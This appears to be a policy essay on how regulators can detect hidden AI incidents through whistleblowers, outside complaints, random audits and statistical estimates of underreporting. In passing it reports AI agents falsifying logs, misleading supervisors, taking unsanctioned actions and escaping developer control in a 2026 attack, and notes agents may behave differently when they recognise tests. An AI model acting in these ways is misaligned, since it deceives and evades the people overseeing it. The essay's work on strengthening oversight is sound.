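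An employer that controls the investigation of a complaint can quietly shape the outcome by choosing who investigates, which records they read and what question they answer. An investigator asked only whether anyone broke the law can clear the company without asking why a log was false. A complaint may also never be properly investigated. The forensic audit manager of ADT, a home security company, wrote that before 2014 its ethics hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, and that nobody adequately investigated them. His team later found more than seven calls over two years about one scheme. He estimated that the scheme cost the company over $100,000, and that a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

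ADT lost money by ignoring those calls, so neglect explains the failure better than gaming does. An overseer should be more suspicious when the investigator reports to the executive named in the complaint, when nobody interviews the complainant, or when the company closes a case without opening the relevant logs. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board govern the internal channel, independently of executives and the legal team, and that employees be able to write to the board directly. A written statement of the question under investigation, which the complainant can dispute, would also make it harder for the investigator to answer an easier question instead.

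### What the number of complaints reveals

Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, tested whether corporate hotlines work. He randomly sampled 250 companies from 685 large and medium-sized listed American firms, and sent nearly all of the sample four invented enquiries through their websites or by email. Each enquiry asked for guidance about a different kind of possible misconduct (manipulated accounts, a bribe, harassment or discrimination), and he checked for an answer after about two weeks.

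He found at least one obstacle to reporting at 20% of the companies, such as a disconnected phone line, an email that bounced back or a link to the wrong page. More than 90% replied in good time, which is evidence against the view that companies set up hotlines only for show. But 13% explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, and these companies were more likely to have recent regulatory violations and signs of weak internal controls. Discouraging anonymity can reduce frivolous complaints and speed up investigations, so the pattern does not prove that these companies wanted fewer reports.

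The test measured replies, and a company can reply politely and then investigate badly. It also left out small companies, whose hotlines may well be worse. The method is still useful to overseers. Soltes suggests that law enforcement agencies test hotlines themselves before giving a company credit for having one, and a regulator could test an AI developer's channel the same way by sending a few emails.

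A broken hotline produces no complaints, which a company can present as good news. 21st Century Fox responded to allegations about a television host by saying that no employee had complained on its hotline. People familiar with the company said nobody there talked about having one. Fox replied that the hotline was more than a decade old, although the company had only recently begun to "highlight" it to employees.

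Stubben and Welch examined the opposite case, in which staff complain a lot. Using a hotline operator's records of reports inside listed American companies, they found that companies with more internal reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and government fines. A busy channel may let managers correct problems before they reach a court. But well-run companies may both attract more reports and stay out of trouble, so the result does not show that adding a hotline would reduce lawsuits. NAVEX, which sells hotlines, makes a similar claim about high volumes in *Turn whistleblower data into your reputational advantage*.

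An overseer should therefore not treat a high count as a bad sign, because companies would respond by discouraging complaints. But if it rewarded a high count, a company could log every question about holiday pay as a report. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wants companies to publish how often staff use their channels and how each case ended. Separate figures for safety complaints, and for those that led to a change, would be harder to inflate. When Transformer interviewed him in December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to publishing such figures.

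### Retaliation

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what happens to whistleblowers, using a random sample of 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. For each case, they filled in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work, and they gave ranges where the sources left some cases unclear.

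| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside the organisation | Over 80% |
| Whistleblower reported anonymously | 13% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career prospects suffered | 43–57% |
| Whistleblower received death threats | 13% |
| Whistleblower had at least some moral motive | At least 87% |

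The shift towards outside bodies suggests that many of these people tried their employer first and gave up, which matches Transformer's account of how whistleblowers reach the press. At least two-thirds first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A delay of that length is short for a long-running fraud but far too long when an AI agent is still active in someone else's computers.

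The sample is weaker evidence of how common retaliation is. Even a perfectly representative sample of 30 cases would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. Beri and Baker also chose from famous, successful cases. Retaliation makes a story more newsworthy, so the true rate may be lower than the sample's. They attribute the low rate of anonymity to the same bias. The sample also leaves out people who stayed silent out of fear.

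If the engineer's employer retaliates after she reports, California law helps her more through the courts than through its fine. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. But if she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, and a court can order it to stop retaliating while the case continues. The Institute for Law & AI expects that she could also win damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts long and expensive lawsuits because the remedies for AI workers are ambiguous.

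An employer can also retaliate without dismissing anyone, by moving an employee to a dull project or holding back a promotion. Ganz and Koch want courts to presume retaliation when an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report, though an employer could avoid this by waiting until the period ends. They also recommend fines set as a share of revenue, compensation for lost equity, and temporary permission to stay in the US for foreign staff who would lose their visas with their jobs. AI safety staff also need protection for reports they make as part of their job. Finding and reporting risks is their ordinary work, so an employer might argue that a researcher who raised an alarm was only doing her job and does not count as a whistleblower.

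### How the overseer's response can expose an informant

An engineer who avoids all these obstacles can still be exposed once her report gets through. In California, she would send a report about catastrophic risk to the Attorney General or a federal authority. California exempts such reports from public records requests but does not require confidentiality or anonymity for these outside channels. And if investigators visit a company only after someone complains, the company can infer from a visit that someone has complained.

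*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this problem. An overseer relies on an informant to learn whether someone is misbehaving, but cannot verify the report. The wrongdoer cannot see the report, but he can see whether the overseer intervenes, and can credibly threaten to punish the informant if that happens. The paper shows that if the overseer's interventions track reports too closely, informants stop reporting.

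Suppose one engineer knows about a manager's misconduct, and that over 100 quarters she would report it in 20. If the overseer investigates only after reports, the manager knows after every visit that she reported. If the overseer also investigates a random 30% of the 80 quiet quarters, it makes 24 more visits, 44 in total, and the chance that any given visit followed a report falls to 45%.

The random visits also make the threat expensive. Suppose the company would earn $10 million by skipping safety tests, but an investigation would wipe out that gain and cost it $15 million. The manager warns the engineer that she will lose her job if investigators ever come. Dismissing her would cost the company $12 million in legal claims, lost work and bad publicity.

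| Overseer's policy | Company threatens the engineer, who stays silent | Company makes no threat, and she reports |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate only after a report | Gains $10 million | Loses $15 million |
| Also investigate 30% of the time when there is no report | Loses $1.1 million on average | Loses $15 million |

Under the first policy, the threat costs the company nothing, because the engineer stays silent and the manager never has to carry it out. The overseer sees no reports and may conclude that all is well. Under the second, investigators arrive 30% of the time even if the engineer says nothing. The manager must then dismiss her, or nobody will believe his next threat. The company expects to keep $7 million from periods without a visit and lose $8.1 million from visits, so the misconduct is no longer profitable.

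Random investigation alone would not have deterred the company, which would still have expected to gain $2.5 million if dismissal had cost it nothing. In this example, the policy works only if retaliation costs the company more than about $8.3 million. California's $10,000 fine is a tiny fraction of that, so an overseer would have to rely on lawsuits and publicity, or investigate more often.

Investigators should also follow the same routine on every visit and request the sensitive log as one of many. If they go straight to the falsified log after a complaint but ask general questions on random visits, the manager can tell which visits were prompted by a complaint. Random visits require staff and a legal power to investigate without a complaint, and they can't help an engineer whose employer has already found her complaint in her email. An overseer could also weaken the link between complaints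 and visits by ignoring some genuine reports, but that would be reckless if an agent might still be causing harm.

An overseer must also convince informants that it will act. Ganz and Koch say the primary deterrent to whistleblowing is the expectation that nothing will happen. The EU Directive requires an authority to acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if no law has been broken, so an engineer who takes the risk of reporting a lawful danger may see no action.

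### AI systems as informants

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) outlines a system in which an AI agent could report its producer through approved channels, first to the company's compliance staff and then, if the matter is urgent or they fail to act, to an independent auditor or a regulator. Investigators would check each report for consistency with the evidence, and a pseudonym would hide which agent had sent it. A separate test, WhistleBench, measures how readily language models disclose apparent wrongdoing without being told to. An AI agent has no visa or equity to lose, and it may see far more of a company's records than any engineer. But the company that trains the agent can monitor and modify it, and could train it to overlook certain conduct or report only trivial matters. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that producers also have reasons not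 to build in reporting, including its cost, the security risk and the loss of their information advantage. An outside evaluator could plant evidence of misconduct in a test environment and see whether the agent reports it, though an agent that recognised the test might behave differently in ordinary use. An agent could also mistake a lawful test for a crime and send confidential data to a regulator. For now, an AI system's report seems most useful as a pointer to logs that a person outside the company can check.

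## Complaints from outside and the problem of too many reports

People outside an AI company can complain without risking a job there. But they see much less than an employee does, and many of them depend on the company in some other way.

| Who might complain | What they can see | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and users | How the model behaves in their own work | The product, and perhaps compensation |
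| Victims of an attack by a model | Traces in their own computer systems | The developer's help in tracing the cause |
| Outside evaluators | The model they test and any records the developer shares | Access that the developer grants |
| Watchdog groups and journalists | Published documents and what insiders tell them | Companies publishing enough to check |
| Rival developers | Published documents, the product and industry gossip | The goodwill of the same regulators |

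Outsiders sometimes know about an incident before the developer does. OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies disclosed some other breakouts only after independent researchers discovered them. However, an agent that falsifies a log inside the company leaves nothing for a customer or victim to notice. Watchdog groups often have little information either. According to CalMatters, only three of 13 companies in a Stanford study regularly reported incidents.

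### Why nobody complains about a favour

Complaints also give an overseer a one-sided picture, because people complain when they are refused something but not when they get something they should not have. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models how this affects officials' decisions. In the model, an official decides whether to grant a client's request. Her evidence may mislead her, while the client knows the right answer. Complaints help her superiors decide which cases to investigate, and they penalise her if they find a mistake. She can therefore avoid scrutiny by giving in to the client. Prendergast's examples include a police officer who lets a suspect go to avoid a complaint about the arrest.

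Suppose an official has evidence that she should refuse a request, and such evidence is right 80% of the time. If she refuses, there is a 20% chance that she is wrong and the client complains. If she grants it, there is an 80% chance that she is wrong, but the client won't complain. So if her superiors investigate every complaint and nothing else, she has a 20% risk of a penalty if she refuses and no risk if she grants the request.

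Her superiors can correct this in several ways. They could check a quarter of granted requests, which would raise her risk of being found wrong if she grants a request to 20%, the same as if she refuses it. If they can check only 10%, that risk is 8%, and they would have to investigate no more than 40% of complaints to lower the risk of refusing to the same level. Or they could let her wait until she is 90% sure before deciding, and then they would need to check only about 11% of granted requests. Prendergast concludes that an agency facing this problem should combine these measures, even though it will look slow and unresponsive to legitimate complaints.

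An AI regulator could face the same temptation. A developer's lawyers may protest if the regulator says an event is reportable, but if it wrongly says the event is not reportable, nobody who knows about the decision has a reason to object. A second official should therefore review a random sample of the decisions that events were not reportable.

Developers can pay customers to keep quiet. Suppose an agent copies a business customer's records and causes $300,000 of damage, and the developer offers the customer $500,000 to keep the matter confidential. Both may be satisfied, but other customers remain exposed to the same fault and the overseer never learns of it. Settlements are normal and aren't evidence of gaming by themselves, but payments well above the loss are more suspicious, as are clauses that forbid contact with regulators. A law could make those clauses void and require developers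 to keep a list of settled safety complaints. An overseer could also contact a random sample of customers who never complained, as Prendergast's superiors do.

An outside evaluator is in much the same position as Prendergast's official, with the developer as the client. The developer will dispute a report that is too harsh and may hire someone else next time. It has no reason to object to one that is too lenient, and few other people have the access to spot the mistake. This can affect the report even if the developer never threatens anyone. Even the investigators of the Hugging Face breach were limited in what they could examine.

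An overseer should be suspicious if a developer drops an evaluator after a critical report, or if the contract lets the developer approve the report's text. Appointing evaluators for fixed terms would make it harder for developers to punish them for critical findings. Having a different team repeat a few of the favourable evaluations would expose any that were too lenient.

### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

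A watchdog group doesn't need inside access to a company if the company publishes promises that outsiders can compare with its conduct. SB 53 makes this possible by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. On this basis, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, twice accused OpenAI in 2026 of breaking the law.

The first accusation, in February, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently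 for long periods, which its tests had not shown this one could do. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability, but said it was confident that it had complied with the law. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model.

In September the group alleged at least three violations that year, this time over missing risk assessments. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a new framework in May that sorts models into risk tiers, then released GPT-5.6 (first as a preview) and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for either. OpenAI had assessed them under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that that framework does not cover loss of control. OpenAI again said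 it was confident in its compliance, describing the older framework as the foundation of its approach and the new one as an explanation of how its practices fit the law.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, so a missing tier is not clearly a breach. But the framework also states that OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. If OpenAI published no such details about loss of control for these models, that is harder to defend than the missing tiers.

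The Midas Project had what Cameron and Gordon call hard information, since anyone can check the documents for a tier. But the documents don't show whether OpenAI assessed the risk and kept the result private or never assessed it. A company can also make itself harder to accuse by adding phrases like "where appropriate" to its next framework. An overseer could then ask the company to record, before each launch, which assessments it considered inappropriate and why.

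Neither accusation is known to have led to an official finding. After the first, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

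California's attorney general has legal powers to demand information but still asks the public for help. When Attorney General Bonta's office announced that it had served a subpoena on OpenAI, it also asked the public for information about this or similar incidents (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It asked again when it sued OpenAI, and said the company had not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office.

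### California's public portal

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), using the same confidential portal as developers, which is linked from the office's SB 53 page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The public cannot see companies' incident reports, but CalMatters notes that the office may share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets redacted. The anonymised annual summary, due from 2027, will also cover incidents reported by the public.

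Confidentiality protects a complainant who fears the company, but it also prevents her from finding out whether the developer reported the same event or whether ten other people did. Nor can a watchdog group compare what a company told the state with what it told the press. The office could reduce this problem without publishing any report, by telling each complainant whether it had classified her event as a critical safety incident and by publishing how many public complaints concerned events that the developer had also reported.

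An outsider will also struggle to judge whether an event meets the legal definition. A customer may see that an agent lied to her, but she cannot know whether its behaviour "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The portal may therefore receive many reports that fall outside the definition, and staff will have to find the important ones.

### How heavier fines can make reports less useful

Banks in the United States have long experience of this problem. They must report transactions they consider suspicious to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when the penalty for failing to report money laundering grows. In the model, a bank that monitors a transfer gets an unreliable sign of whether it is laundering. The bank can report the transfer or stay silent, but a short report can't convey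 how suspicious the transfer looked. The government fines the bank if it later proves that an unreported transfer was laundering, but never fines it for reporting an innocent customer.

Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the sign is right nine times in ten. The bank will see 180 suspicious transfers, 90 of them laundering, and 820 that look innocent, 10 of them laundering. Monitoring costs $20 a transfer, a report costs $100, and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering.

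A report costs the bank $100, so the bank will report a transfer that looks innocent if the expected fine for not reporting it is higher than that. Such a transfer has about a 1.2% chance of being laundering, and the government then has a 5% chance of uncovering it, so the expected fine exceeds $100 once the fine itself passes $164,000. If the fine is below about $8,400, the bank won't monitor transfers at all.

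| Fine for each missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Share that concern laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $8,400 | Does not monitor | 0 | None |
| $8,400 to $164,000 | Reports suspicious transfers | 180 | 50% |
| Above $164,000 | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 10% |

With the heaviest fines, the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, and the government learns nothing because it already knew that 10% of all transfers were laundering. The fine above which the bank reports everything also falls when the government investigates harder. If the government uncovered 10% of unreported laundering, that limit would be $82,000. Takáts therefore argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because a government that takes the harm more seriously will investigate more anyway.

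American policy went the other way. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed each year grew by an average of 20,381 a year from 1997 to 2000 and 44,531 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN itself warned in 2005 that banks seemed increasingly convinced that the way to avoid trouble was to file more reports, whether or not the activity was suspicious. Reports from all types of institution grew from fewer than 700,000 in 2004 to about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, by FinCEN's count.

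These trends fit the model but don't prove it. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and total filings grew partly because new rules extended the duty to report to casinos and other businesses. There is also some evidence against a simple version of the theory. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This study and Takáts's argument about fines may both be right, because inspectors can tell a bank which reports are useful, as well as giving it a reason not to miss any.

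Takáts treats banks as honest informants who report on other people. An AI developer reports on itself and may have something to hide, so cutting fines to reduce trivial reports could also encourage it to conceal serious incidents. Suppose a developer is unsure whether a minor event is reportable, and a report would cost it $20,000. If the fine for not reporting is California's maximum of $1 million, reporting is cheaper on average when the developer sees more than a 2% chance of being fined. If the fine were $50 million, a 0.04% chance would be enough, and a cautious lawyer could see that much risk in almost any event. An overseer that wants heavier fines therefore also needs to define more clearly which events must be reported.

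### Sentinels who care too much

A sentinel can also raise too many alarms because it cares more than the overseer does. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec showed this in a model of American appeals courts, which Cameron and Gordon summarise. Three judges decide a case, and the Supreme Court can't easily tell whether they have followed its doctrine. A judge on the panel who shares the Supreme Court's views can signal a departure by dissenting. But a judge with more extreme views will also dissent over small departures that the Supreme Court would rather not spend time correcting. If this happens too often, the Supreme Court may start to ignore the judge's dissents, including those about serious departures.

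These alarms can be accurate, since the small departures are real. A watchdog group that reports every missing heading in a safety document as a violation of SB 53 could lose an overseer's attention in the same way. It would do better to rank its complaints by seriousness and publish the ranking, so that an overseer could judge the group's record on the ones it considered serious.

### Flooding, defensive reporting and honest excess

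Suppose an overseer receives 100 reports in a year, 20 of them about real and serious incidents, and its staff can examine 100 reports a year. They find all 20 incidents. The next year there are still 20 serious incidents, but the total number of reports rises to 2,000. If staff pick 100 reports at random, they should expect to find one serious incident, and they have about a 36% chance of finding none. They still do as much work as before, so measuring their workload won't reveal the problem.

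A company might cause such a rise in reports through deliberate flooding, filing hundreds of trivial reports to hide one damaging one. Defensive reporting also produces many trivial reports, but the company files them to avoid blame for missing something and may have nothing to hide. Candour can also lead to too many reports. According to Reuters, OpenAI published a policy in September 2026 of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", which will presumably bring in some that turn out not to matter.

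The pattern of filing may help to distinguish defensive reporting from flooding. Defensive reporting should rise across many companies after one of them receives a large fine, while flooding should come from one company around the date of a serious event. But a serious event may also prompt a company to search its records and find many small problems, so a burst of reports isn't proof of flooding. Internal messages about why staff filed the reports would be much better evidence.

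Lower fines, or Takáts's proposed "safe harbour" from fines for banks that report well, should reduce defensive reporting, but they would do little about a company that files reports to distract its overseer. For that problem, the overseer could require each company to name its three most serious events every quarter. A company later found to have left a grave event off the list would struggle to explain the omission as an accident.

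Machine-written complaints could flood a public portal even if no company is involved. Prendergast points out that complaints are informative only if making one takes some effort, but not too much. If it takes a great deal, nobody complains, and if it takes almost none, everyone who dislikes a decision complains, whether or not the decision was wrong. With a language model, writing takes almost no effort, and one person could send 1,000 complaints with different wording and invented details. But language models also help honest people who can't write a formal complaint, so rejecting everything that looks machine-written would be a mistake. It would be more sensible to ask for something that can be checked, such as the time of the event and an extract from the affected system's logs.

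**Complaints by rivals** may be better informed than those from the public, because rivals have the expertise to recognise a dangerous failure. But rivals also have reasons to exaggerate, or to file just before a competitor's launch. An overseer can use a rival's evidence without trusting its conclusions, and should ask the accused company what the rival left out. A rival's silence should not reassure the overseer much, because two companies that know of each other's incidents may both keep quiet for fear of being reported in return.

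### Sorting, charging and punishing

An overseer with too many reports can sort them, make them harder to file or punish people who file in bad faith. The table applies each remedy to the 2,000 reports in the earlier example. Each remedy's effect is invented, and half of the 1,980 worthless reports are assumed to be in bad faith.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Serious incidents staff should expect to find | Serious reports never filed |
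|---|---|---|---|
| None | Staff examine 100 of 2,000 at random | 1 | 0 |
| Triage | Marks 80% of serious and 10% of worthless reports as urgent; staff examine 100 urgent ones | 7.5 | 0 |
| Filing cost | Deters 80% of worthless and 25% of serious reports | 3.6 | 5 |
| Penalty for bad faith | Deters all bad-faith and 10% of serious reports | 1.8 | 2 |

Triage means sorting reports quickly by apparent urgency before examining any closely. It does best here, though a less accurate sorting method could easily change that. Its main advantage is that it deters nobody. Even the four serious reports it wrongly marks as routine stay on file, so staff can return to them if new evidence appears.

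People can game triage once they learn how it works. A company could describe a grave event in dull language, and a malicious complainant could add the words that mark a report as urgent. Staff should therefore also examine some of the reports sorted as routine. If they spent 20 of their 100 examinations on these, they would expect to find about six serious incidents instead of 7.5, but they could estimate how many serious incidents the sorting missed and check whether it repeatedly misclassified one company's reports.

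A filing fee would deter individuals more than large companies. Takáts proposes charging banks a fee for each report, because every needless report makes the others less useful. A $10,000 fee might stop a large developer from reporting trivial events just in case, but it would hardly affect the decision whether to report a serious incident when reporting it already costs $20 million. The same fee would stop almost every member of the public from reporting, and even a long form would put off some of them. It makes more sense to charge large developers for reports above a generous yearly allowance and let individuals file for free.

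Penalties for bad faith meet Lupia and McCubbins's condition that lying should have consequences for the liar. They are also the remedy most likely to frighten an honest complainant, who may worry that an investigator will mistake an error for a lie. If the fine is $10,000 and she thinks there is a 5% chance of such a mistake, she can expect to lose $500 on average by complaining, and she may gain nothing personally if her complaint succeeds. Penalties also can't be imposed on people who file anonymously, as someone sending thousands of machine-written complaints probably will.

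Penalties suit rival companies better, since they can check their evidence and pay a lawyer before filing. An overseer could punish only statements that the complainant knew to be false, and let anyone withdraw an honest mistake without penalty. It could also give lower priority to reports from complainants who have repeatedly misled it, as long as staff still examine a few of those reports at random.

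## Checking reports against inspection and independent evidence

Even if an overseer sorts reports perfectly, it cannot learn from them about incidents that nobody reported. To know whether a company that files few reports has few incidents or fails to report them, the overseer needs evidence that exists whether or not the company decides to report.

### Random audits of logs

Suppose a developer ran 10,000 agent sessions last year and reported 40 incidents. An inspector picks 200 sessions at random, reads their logs and finds a reportable event in four of them. That is 2% of the sample, which suggests about 200 events for the year. With such a small sample, the true number could be from about 55 to 500, but even 55 is more than the 40 the developer reported.

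The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a similar check on injury reports. Until 2011 it surveyed at least 60,000 workplaces in hazardous industries each year. According to Johnson, Levine and Toffel's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), OSHA compared a random sample of the answers with the injury logs that employers must keep, and imposed large fines for inaccurate answers. These audits found little misreporting. OSHA also listed some workplaces for inspection because they had not answered the survey or had reported very low injury rates.

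Such an audit shows only that the employer copied its log faithfully. If a worker never mentioned an injury, it appears in neither document. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that employers report amputations quite accurately but are more likely to misreport slow or hard-to-diagnose harm, such as hearing loss. An AI developer's log may have the same weakness, because an agent that crashes a server leaves a more obvious trace than one that misleads its supervisor.

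The company may also have monitored only part of what its agents did. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that year's AI incidents, reports that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two disclosed cases. If a monitor checks a random fifth of samples and finds all six events in them, there were probably about 30 in total. But if the company monitored the tasks it thought riskiest, multiplying by five would overestimate the total. An inspector therefore has to ask how the company chose what to monitor.

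### Records the company does not control

An overseer can compare employers' reports of workplace injuries with insurance claims. It could check reports of AI incidents against a victim's server logs, a cloud provider's bills or the history of a public software repository. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount how the research organisation Transluce used public records to trace AI agents' activity back two months further than anyone had known.

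Criminologists estimate how much crime is missing from police records partly by asking people about crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) weights each recorded crime using the estimated chance that the police hear of it. If the police hear of one assault in four, each recorded assault counts as four. An overseer could survey a developer's business customers in confidence and weight the incidents reported to it in the same way. The survey would miss any event that the customers did not notice.

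Sometimes an event is in the records but under the wrong label. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) estimates how many road crashes involved animals, based on each crash's features other than whether the agency coded it as an animal crash. The difference between the estimated and recorded rates is the apparent under-reporting. Nobody knows the true rate, so the paper tests the method by relabelling 25%, 50% or 75% of confirmed animal crashes as something else. If confirmed cases make up 4% of all crashes and half of them are relabelled, the recorded rate falls to 2%, and the method should find a gap of two percentage points.

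An overseer could test an automated search of a developer's logs in the same way, by hiding the labels on incidents the developer has already admitted and checking whether the search finds them. However, a search that finds admitted incidents could still miss concealed ones if they are a different kind of event.

### Gaps between companies and jumps over time

Similar companies should report similar numbers of incidents. Suppose five developers run about the same number of agents on the same kinds of task. Four report about ten incidents a year each, and the fifth reports one. If the fifth had the same incident rate as the others, it would report one or none by chance only about once in 2,000 years. But if the usual number were two a year, a company would report none in about 14% of years, so this comparison works poorly for rare disasters.

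The comparison also requires a measure of each company's activity, such as the number of runs. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (8%) in a July 2026 evaluation. Lemieux and Abouzeid contrast this with the developers' disclosures, which do not count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The institute had turned on internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. A developer with few incidents may also have better safeguards than its rivals. A gap is a reason to audit a company's logs, but it does not by itself show that the company hid anything.

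Overseers can also test reports by comparing them before and after a rule change, which can alter what companies report overnight but is unlikely to alter what their agents do so quickly. If a developer reports three incidents a quarter until the fine for not reporting rises, and then reports 12, it probably had unreported incidents before. If the count drops just after a law exempts tests, an inspector should check how many events the company has newly classified as tests. Companies often install new monitoring tools when a law changes, which would also raise the count, so the overseer should ask when the tools came into use. The overseer could also compare the developer with one that the change did not affect.

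### Estimating a hidden total from two lists

Suppose a developer lists 40 events from the past year, and outsiders such as customers and researchers list 25. Five events appear on both lists. The developer therefore caught five of the outsiders' 25 events, or 20%. If it caught the same share of all events, its 40 are 20% of the total, which is

40 × 25 ÷ 5 = 200

Together, the lists contain 60 different events, so about 140 appear on neither. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains that biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and see what share of a later catch is tagged.

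The estimate is rough because it rests on only five matches. One more match would lower it to 167, and one fewer would raise it to 250. Both lists must also define an event the same way. If an agent attacks ten companies, the developer may count that as one event while the outsiders count it as ten.

Dependence between the lists is a more serious problem. The formula assumes that an event's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. If the same events tend to reach both lists, for example because they are easier to notice, the lists share more events and the estimate is too low. Suppose 50 of the 200 events are conspicuous. The developer lists 30 of these and 10 of the rest, while the outsiders list 20 and 5. The lists would then share about 12 events, and the formula would give a total of just over 80.

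*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of the method to deaths at sea and estimates that existing records captured between 62% and 81% of them. It notes that this kind of dependence tends to make estimates of the hidden number conservative.

Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Journalists may leave out events the developer has already announced, because those events are no longer news. If they dropped three of the five shared events, the lists would contain 40 and 22 events with two in common, and the estimate would rise to 440.

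A company could exploit the method by reporting every event that outsiders are likely to find and hiding the others. In the example, it would report the outsiders' 25 events and 15 more. All 25 would match, so the formula would give a total of 40, exactly what the company reported, even though it had hidden another 160. An overseer can make this harder by keeping the outsiders' list confidential and by checking whether the company reported each event before or after it learned that outsiders knew. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) addresses the statistical side of the problem. The best second list probably comes from a random audit, because the company cannot influence which sessions the inspector draws.

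### Who found 480 public AI incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined who had detected publicly known AI failures. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such failures, and narrowed them to 480 by keeping only incidents from 2020 to 2026 and excluding categories such as deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of the 480, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or legal proceedings had revealed the other 456.

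Companies may notice more than one incident in 20, because when a company finds a fault and repairs it quietly, the incident rarely enters a public database. If companies had detected another 900 incidents that never became public, the share they detected would rise from 24 of 480 (5%) to 924 of 1,380 (67%). Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably under-represents such cases. The sample also omits incidents that nobody noticed.

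The paper's comparison of the two groups is weaker still. It rates 87.5% of internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with the EU AI Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the others. But its automated coding used how an incident was detected as one of the signs of compliance, so the method itself produced some of the difference. Many of the incidents also predate the duty. The count does suggest that the public learns about AI failures mainly from outsiders, which is a reason to keep complaint channels open to them.

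### What random inspections add

Audits and estimates can reveal hidden incidents, and inspections may also prevent some. This preventive effect is hard to measure when inspectors respond to accidents, because a workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably improve even without an inspection. Short and Toffel's evidence that inspected facilities disclose more has a similar weakness, because those inspections were not randomly assigned.

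California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. All were in high-injury industries, and the data covered 1996 to 2006.

| Outcome after a random inspection | Change relative to the comparison group | 95% confidence interval |
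|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 9.4% lower | 2.1% to 17.7% lower |
| Cost of injuries | 26% lower | 8.3% to 51.3% lower |
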